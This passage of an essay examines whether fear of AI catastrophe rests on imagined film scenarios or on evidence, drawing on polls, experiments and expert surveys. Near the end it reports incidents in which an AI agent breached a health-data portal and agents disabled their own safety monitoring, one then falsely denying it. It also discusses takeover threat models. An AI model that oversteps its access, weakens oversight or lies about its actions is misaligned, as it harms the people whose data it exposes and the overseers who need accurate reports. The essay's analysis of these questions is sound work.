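Support for a pause depends on what other options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Politico poll found 48% for a pause and 31% for carrying on, with 22% unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. People who would settle for a slowdown may well support a pause when a slowdown isn't an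 option.

Only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument put AI among their top two issues. Overall, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and prioritized AI, or roughly a third of those who prioritized it, which is not much higher than the 27% among all voters. The comparison is crude because the figures are small and rounded, but it suggests that most voters who prioritize AI do so for reasons other than extinction.

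Perhaps people don't act on a danger they have only pictured. The pollsters' explanation is that AI stays theoretical for voters until it affects their lives. Many of the 27% may also not quite believe their answer, and might answer differently if they had to bet on it.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Unlike polls, experiments can show what causes concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

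Three groups of participants each read five news headlines and opening lines. One group read about AI threatening humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

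Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one. The increase on a five-point scale was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, the latter equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

"Capability" is an awkward measure because the question asked how likely people thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and a person can think AI is capable of a harm without thinking the harm is likely. Hoes and Gilardi realized that the item might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The best test of the weak claim would be whether the catastrophe headlines changed people's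 ratings of how likely a catastrophe was within ten years. They don't report this in the article, so their result supports the weak claim only loosely.

People rated present harms well above catastrophe on capability and likelihood, even after reading about catastrophe. Gilardi said in a press release, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, that people were "much more worried" about present risks. This goes a little beyond the data, because the main questions were about what AI might do, not how worried people were. Oddly, people rated the impact of a catastrophe as about as significant, on average, as that of present harms, although a catastrophe would end or ruin everyone's life. They may have given anything bad a high score without comparing the harms.

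The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and there was no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, catastrophe headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the effect was only borderline significant after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, catastrophe headlines raised AI's rated capability to cause present harms by 0.18 on a five-point scale. Similarly, Norwich filmgoers were more worried about radioactive waste after seeing a film about climate change. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, argues that concerns about AI generally go together.

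The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but points out that funders and regulators could still neglect those harms. It adds that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers vivid, and that researchers have not yet established whether this has any effect of its own.

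Readers who see a headline in what looks like a serious newspaper saying that AI could escape human control may also reasonably infer that informed people are worried, and raise their estimates of the risk for that reason. Their answers would be the same as those of readers who merely found a catastrophe easier to picture.

### An evening at Harvard

A much smaller study did collect probability estimates. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

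*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analysed responses from the 89 attendees, out of about 180, who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

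The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. This makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Because the middle ranges are 20 points wide, the median could only stay the same or move by at least 20 points.

Answers changed most among people who knew least about the subject:

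| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, but ten is a small sample. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had read a great deal (22%), there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that none of ten would do so. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the two who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend. They asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone who had just heard a striking new argument might have decided that they had known only "a little" before. This would exaggerate the pattern.

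The audience was not representative of the public. People who attend a talk with that title are probably already worried about AI. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Self-selection alone can't explain why individuals changed their answers during the evening, but it makes it hard to say whether other audiences would do the same. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the remaining sample would overstate the talk's effect.

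There was no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after an hour of any serious discussion of AI, or just because they answered the same question twice. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who argued that AI will probably kill everyone, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study together, so neither was a neutral judge of the event. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, when the feeling might have faded, as it had for some of the Norwich filmgoers.

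Kestin and Soares report that the data were 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as if people were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain why 29 people moved up and only six moved down, but this result doesn't help determine whether arguments, images or politeness moved them.

They suggest that people really were updating their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But Koehler reviewed experiments in which people imagined or explained a single outcome, and found that this also made them more confident in it. Newcomers' estimates moved more, but that doesn't settle the question either, because newcomers had both more arguments to learn and less knowledge to restrain their imaginations.

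Kestin's counterarguments are a better clue to whether the audience was swayed only by neglecting alternatives. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Baseball fans became less confident in a Montreal victory when they considered a plausible rival, so if neglect were the only cause, Kestin's questions should have limited the effect. Estimates rose anyway, perhaps because Soares had good answers or because the audience never found the alternatives plausible.

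### Why experts disagree

Experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from almost 0 to 99%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published research or professional experience in machine learning, and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the danger of catastrophe. Experts in the second cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge.

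Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know the arguments well. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

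Field suspects that much scepticism about catastrophic risks comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate these risks. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship, and about 90% of the people he emailed never replied.

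His survey also included an experiment in which he randomly assigned the experts to read one of four passages: an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. The experts rated the same statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not reliably, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects.

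The vivid scenario had no detectable advantage over the argument or even the ordinary article. This fits the idea that imagining has little effect on people with settled views. But only 87 experts reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could probably have detected only a large difference. Vividness may even have put some readers off. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events" in the assigned passage. Another, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, described AI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies".

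### How surveys ask experts about extinction

The 5% figure for AI researchers comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by the research group AI Impacts. Critics objected to its wording in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought they took the danger for granted and asked how much to worry, when the risks needed careful analysis. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

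If asking about extinction makes people think of it, the question itself could raise their estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes some safeguards in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. Those who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried specialists did not produce that figure. This result also fits poorly with Field's theory that unfamiliarity makes people sceptical.

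Each respondent saw one of three versions of the survey's main extinction question. Researchers who estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similar disaster gave a median of 5%. Those who estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it gave a median of 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause a disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more likely, as it did when forecasters read about an invasion of Poland. But medians in such surveys tend to fall on round numbers, so a small difference in opinion could also have doubled the figure. If naming a cause has this effect, the more specific question that van Erven wanted might have produced more alarming answers.

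Others suspect that "5%" means something far smaller, especially since the public's estimate of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question format changed. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The argument about whole numbers counts against rounding, but it is weaker against the possibility that people use "5%" loosely, because they would have no smaller number in mind to round.

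She concedes that nobody knows exactly which outcomes the researchers had in mind. The question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction. A researcher who pictures a permanent AI-run dictatorship and one who pictures everyone dead could both answer 5%. Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

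### Telling images from arguments

Hoes and Gilardi's result fits judgment by imaginability fairly well, because five short headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe even though they contain little argument. The growing number of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction better fits the explanation that people learned about AI, since the films stayed much the same while AI and the public debate about it changed. The Harvard results fit both explanations equally well. The finding that Britons named AI more often when it was on a list also fits both equally well, because a list can remind people of a film or of something they once read.

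Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning people to four groups. The first would read a gripping story of a machine takeover that gives no reason to expect one. The second would read a plain argument that advanced AI might resist control, with no scenes or characters. The third would read both, and the fourth would read something unrelated. Everyone would then rate how easily they could picture a takeover, answer questions testing whether they understood the argument, and estimate the probability of a takeover both as a percentage and as "1 in X". They would give their estimates again a month later. About 1,200 people per group, as in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, should be enough to detect a modest effect.

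If ease of imagining drives the estimates, the story alone should raise them, and the argument should raise them only to the extent that it makes a takeover easier to picture. If people are learning from reasons, the argument should raise the estimates more than either the story or an obviously flawed version of the argument does.

A fifth group would be the best test. Its members would read an equally gripping story of a takeover, then a sound explanation of why those events could not happen. They would find a takeover easier to picture but have less reason to expect one. If people judge probability by imaginability, this group's estimates should be higher than those of the group that read something unrelated, but not if people learn from the arguments they read.

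## Does imaginability discredit concern about AI?

If researchers ran that experiment and found that people judge the danger from AI mainly by how easily they can picture it, critics would probably say this discredits the fear. But some of the people most worried about AI cite the same psychology to explain why the public isn't worried enough.

### The argument that the fear comes from films

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the best-known statement of the critics' argument in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that people are poor at estimating small probabilities and instead play out scenarios in their minds. "If two scenarios are equally imaginable, they may be considered equally probable", he wrote, and people will then worry no more about a real hazard than about a science-fiction plot. Pinker hedges the strong claim with "may", and the essay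 cites no experiment that tested it.

Pinker worried mainly about the dangers that lose attention as a result. He thought climate change and nuclear war were real threats, and that adding robot takeovers to the list would make them seem less urgent. Hoes and Gilardi later found no consistent sign that reading about an AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms, though they didn't ask about climate change or nuclear war. Pinker also thought false alarms could be dangerous in themselves. His example was the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which he blamed on American fears of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

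Later critics have applied the argument more directly to AI. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggested that people's views may depend on how deeply they internalized *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extended the argument to experts. He thinks science fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that it can make an idea seem established whether or not it is sound.

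The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge an AI catastrophe likely because they find it easy to imagine.
2. They find it easy to imagine because they know it from fiction, not because such things happen often.
3. When ease of imagining comes from fiction, it is no guide to probability.
4. Their judgment is therefore no evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

The third premise is the most secure because fiction would have made the catastrophe easy to picture whether or not it was coming, which is the reason given in the burst-pipe example. The second premise was reasonable in 2018, when there were hardly any real cases of AI escaping control for people to remember.

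The first premise is the weakest. Experiments support the claim that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but the argument works only if ease of imagining accounts for most of the fear, and nobody has shown that it does. The students in Budapest could easily describe machine dictatorships, but most didn't expect one.

### The argument that people worry too little

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argued that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He cited Kates's flood-plain study and later research on dams and levees, which make floods rarer but seem to give people a false sense of security. People then take fewer precautions, and each flood does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. If people treat other hazards the same way, a society that copes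 well with small accidents may neglect large ones.

In *Not Built to Think About AI*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011), a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that people have never encountered an AI that wiped out humanity, so the availability heuristic makes one seem incredibly unlikely. Films can add to the false comfort, because their heroes usually win at the last minute. Muehlhauser quoted a programmer who had told a radio interviewer that a real superintelligence would be much worse than *The Terminator*. When the interviewer asked what could be worse than people hiding in burnt-out buildings while lasers shot at them, the programmer answered that all the people would be dead.

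The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named this kind of distortion *good-story bias* in *Existential Risks* (2002). If people get their sense of a realistic future from films and novels, they will overestimate scenarios that make good stories and dismiss the dull ones. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, because it would be dull to watch, but Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

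Correcting for good-story bias could therefore raise a person's estimate of the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a war against robots a 2% chance and a sudden, undramatic extinction a 0.1% chance, for a total of 2.1%. If they then halve the first figure to 1% and raise the second to 2%, the total rises to 3%. If they instead raise the second only to 0.5%, the total falls to 1.5%. Bostrom said only that the total might rise, and he called the research on biases in estimating risk ambiguous.

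All three writers also reject films as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the *Terminator* story as a historical case, as if its nuclear war had happened on some other planet and might happen here too. He didn't think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the story.

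Yudkowsky also objected to starting a discussion with a film. If AI could turn out in about 1,000 equally likely ways, and one of them resembles *The Matrix*, singling that one out takes enough evidence to halve the possibilities about ten times (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled it out without that evidence, and may also lean towards 50% because the question is yes-or-no. A critic who shows that the future won't be like *The Matrix* has ruled out one of the 1,000 possibilities.

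The argument that people worry too little has weaknesses of its own. Muehlhauser argued that availability leads people to base their expectations of AI on films, and also that it makes an AI catastrophe seem unlikely because they have never seen one. Both effects could be real, but a heuristic that can explain both overestimates and underestimates can't be used to show which mistake people are making. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also relied on the 1978 study of causes of death, and Pachur's later analysis casts doubt on its finding that people overestimate how often dramatic causes kill.

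Pinker and Yudkowsky also disagree about lists of dangers. Pinker wrote that the more ways people can imagine things going badly, the more likely they think it is that something will, and he said this inflates their estimates. But an outcome that can happen in more ways is more likely, and Yudkowsky cited evidence that people underestimate the probability of such outcomes. A longer list might therefore push estimates too high or correct estimates that were too low. Researchers can tell which only when they know the true probability, which they don't for AI.

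### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Suppose a woman dreams about a fire and wakes up convinced that her smoke alarm is broken. The dream isn't evidence either way, but she can find out whether the alarm works by pressing the test button.

Critics who discredit the source of a belief about AI are in the same position. If they are right about films, people should return to the probability that the rest of their evidence supports, which might be very low or quite high. Similarly, a novel about an asteroid may reveal a lot about its author's anxieties, but estimating the yearly chance of an impact requires astronomy. Pinker accepted in his essay that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Yudkowsky went further, writing that every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit some psychological error, so critics should first show that a claim is factually wrong. He asked,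 "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

Pinker did offer factual arguments in *We're told to fear robots*, another extract from his book, published in Popular Science. He argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a system can have it without wanting to dominate anyone. In his view, natural selection made people competitive, but engineers can design AI without that drive. He also found it absurd to think that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it.

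These arguments don't depend on films about robots, and neither does the reply to the first. Muehlhauser argued that an AI would need no urge to dominate, because a system with almost any goal could use the resources people depend on and would expect them to resist. Choosing between these views requires evidence about how AI systems behave, which the psychology of imagination doesn't provide.

The argument from films also applies only to people whose worry depends on images. Someone who became worried because people who build AI are worried is relying on testimony instead. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade at about 10%, and that Anthropic's chief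 executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed.

A critic needs a different argument to discredit that. The science writer Philip Ball offers one in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), where he calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed. A company may well gain from making its product sound powerful, which is a reason to give its warnings less weight. That reason applies less to Coxon, who gave up his job. Like the argument from films, Ball's argument can at most remove a reason for worry.

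Grba's extension to experts is harder to assess. Researchers who read science fiction as teenagers may have found AI takeover worth studying for that reason. But a person can get an idea from a novel and then find good evidence for it. The physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs before he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could make a weapon, Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist of the time, replied "Nuts!", according to Yudkowsky. People remember this story because Szilard was right, and nobody keeps track of the ideas from novels that experts correctly rejected.

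It would be more damaging to the case for concern if researchers had never gone beyond the stories. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI as AI that had become conscious, and one expected it to develop motives once it was aware of its own mortality, which closely resembles a film plot. However, the review covered only papers indexed by September 2024 and left out books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place. The review shows that part of the academic literature is weak, but the best arguments may be elsewhere.

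Critics sometimes dismiss a danger just because it sounds like science fiction. The forum post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* replies that fiction also anticipated AI's present harms. In a 1958 short story, a man wins an art competition with a machine's drawing, and in 2022 an image made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In another 1958 story, officials arrest a man for a murder that a computer has predicted, decades before police forces used software to predict crime.

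A commenter on the post gave a fairer version of the critics' point, which is that takeover has so far happened only in stories and seems to need other things that also exist only in stories, such as microscopic robots or mind control. On this view, someone who thinks takeover is imminent has probably taken fiction as a guide. Few critics, the commenter said, think an event is impossible just because someone wrote a story about it.

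That is a reasonable suspicion if the person has no other grounds. How much it counts against the danger itself depends on whether takeover needs those inventions. Examples of stories that came true can't settle that, because the commenter could match each one with an idea, such as teleportation, that shows no sign of coming true.

### Hopes and reassurances

Anyone who discounts fears of AI because they are vivid should discount vivid hopes too. A world without cancer is as easy to picture as a ruined city, and picturing it is just as poor a guide to what AI will do. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos by people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up and scholars who focus on its present harms. They found that all three groups rely on imagined futures but make different assumptions about what AI is and how much control people have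 over it.

Even Pinker turned to a film when he wanted to reassure his readers. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he pointed out, an astronaut stops the computer HAL with a screwdriver. That is no better as evidence that people could switch off a dangerous AI than *The Terminator* is as evidence that they couldn't. (HAL has also killed the rest of the crew by then.)

A reassurance can also be too detailed. Yudkowsky's example was a claim that nobody need worry about a war fought with microscopic machines, because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, prevent its spread and control it until someone builds a perfect defence. Every step has to succeed, so the conjunction rule applies to this story as much as to *AI 2027*.

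Many people have no picture of the future and expect life to go on much as it has. That expectation is easy to form because every day so far has supported it. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative recalls hiding under a school desk during nuclear drills and later hearing that climate change would kill everyone. Neither catastrophe happened, so he was sceptical about AI.

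His experience is a good reason to doubt people who keep announcing the end of the world. It is weaker evidence that the world is safe, because nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. For this reason, Bostrom warned against treating humanity's survival so far as proof that it is hard to wipe out. The same reasoning doesn't excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters, because people would have survived those to record them. Pinker's example is the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. The world spent about $100 billion preparing for it, and countries that had done nothing had no serious trouble either.

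The columnist then asked an AI system how AI could cause human extinction. He found some of its answers "scarily plausible" and became less sceptical. He may have learned something about the danger, but he describes asking only how extinction could happen. A chatbot could have given equally fluent reasons why it won't, and the baseball study suggests he should have asked for those too.

### When there is no base rate

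Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think experts' estimates are hardly a better guide than films. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, derive the probability from a reliable theory, or point to a good track record.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use theory to work out from them how often a huge one should occur. Neither past cases nor theory can give us the probability of an AI takeover, because nothing like one has happened and no accepted theory predicts when one would.

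They read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and found mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. Nobody has shown that the forecasters judged these stories by how easily they came to mind. But if an estimate is based on little except stories, the argument from films may apply to experts as well.

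Narayanan and Kapoor also think a track record can't help. A forecaster who gave the exact probability of every event, but never went below 1%, would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this forecaster would differ from a perfect one on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those. Under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, the average difference in their scores would be about 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

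The problem is less severe if the test concentrates on rare events. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every question had a true probability below 1%, the test would need about a thousand questions by a rough calculation, which a large study could manage. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would still apply, because someone who is good at estimating deaths from bee stings may know nothing useful about AI.

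Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. In a footnote they accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set those reasons aside because they think anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom must justify it. That may be a good rule for making policy, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, and they don't claim to know that the risk is small.

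In a reply titled *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting website Metaculus points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions of their own, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They have no base rate for that either, and because they give no number, nobody can tell how large an increase they expect.

She also thinks people can use numbers to see what they should learn from events. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack that relied on AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%, because they already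 expected something like it.

The first person's numbers don't fit together. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, already makes 1 in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. In general:

P(catastrophe, given the incident) ≤ P(catastrophe) ÷ P(incident)

An incident that had a 1% chance of happening can therefore raise an estimate at most a hundredfold, in this case to 1 in 10,000. The mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the first person had called both events "very unlikely".

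But people's estimates can be perfectly consistent and still all come from films. Hickman's best evidence that forecasts can be accurate without a clear base rate comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. They could follow troop movements and knew of earlier invasions. Forecasters of an AI takeover have much less evidence, so one success with Ukraine is weak evidence of how well they will do.

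### Real cases to recall

Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had yet "made a move toward taking over the lab". At the time, people who wanted an example of AI escaping control had to look to fiction, but by late 2026 they could find real examples.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not find out about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

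Another case is closer to what Pinker had in mind. In October, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Neither agent took over a lab, but Pinker's remark is no longer very reassuring.

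These cases weaken the second premise of the argument from films, because people can now see AI act against its makers' wishes outside fiction. Even the Los Angeles Times' skeptical column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) traces the current fear to recent episodes of uncontrolled hacking rather than to the *Terminator* films. O'Connell, who didn't believe the warnings when he first heard them a decade ago, writes that AI was then a vague idea from science fiction and is no longer an abstraction.

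Films may still affect how people interpret the real cases. News reports often say that an agent has "gone rogue", which suggests a machine with a will of its own. The Los Angeles Times columnist objects that the agents are still under human control, and that the people in charge encouraged their behaviour and then stopped paying attention. He may be right about who is to blame, but this does not clearly make a worse accident unlikely, since careless people may also end up in charge of more capable systems.

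How much the Australian breach should change someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how likely they thought such a breach was. By the formula above, someone who had given it an even chance can at most double their estimate, while someone who had given it a 1 in 100 chance can raise theirs up to a hundredfold. If breaches like this were equally likely whether or not a catastrophe was coming, neither person should change their estimate at all.

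A breach is also weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organization RAND, told readers to think of extinction forecasts as "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined how AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They concluded that they couldn't rule it out, but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles. A break-in at a data portal provides little evidence about those obstacles, though it does show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and that companies can be slow to admit it.

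Someone who judges the danger by how easily such cases come to mind could overestimate it. Agents complete huge numbers of tasks without breaking into anything, and those tasks rarely make the news. To learn how often agents misbehave, people would need to know how many tasks agents perform as well as how many go wrong.

Remembering real cases could also make people worry too little, as remembering recent floods seems to have done on the flood plains Kates studied. People who remember the Australian breach, which did little direct harm, may come to think of AI accidents as embarrassing for a company and annoying to a prime minister, and find much worse ones hard to imagine.
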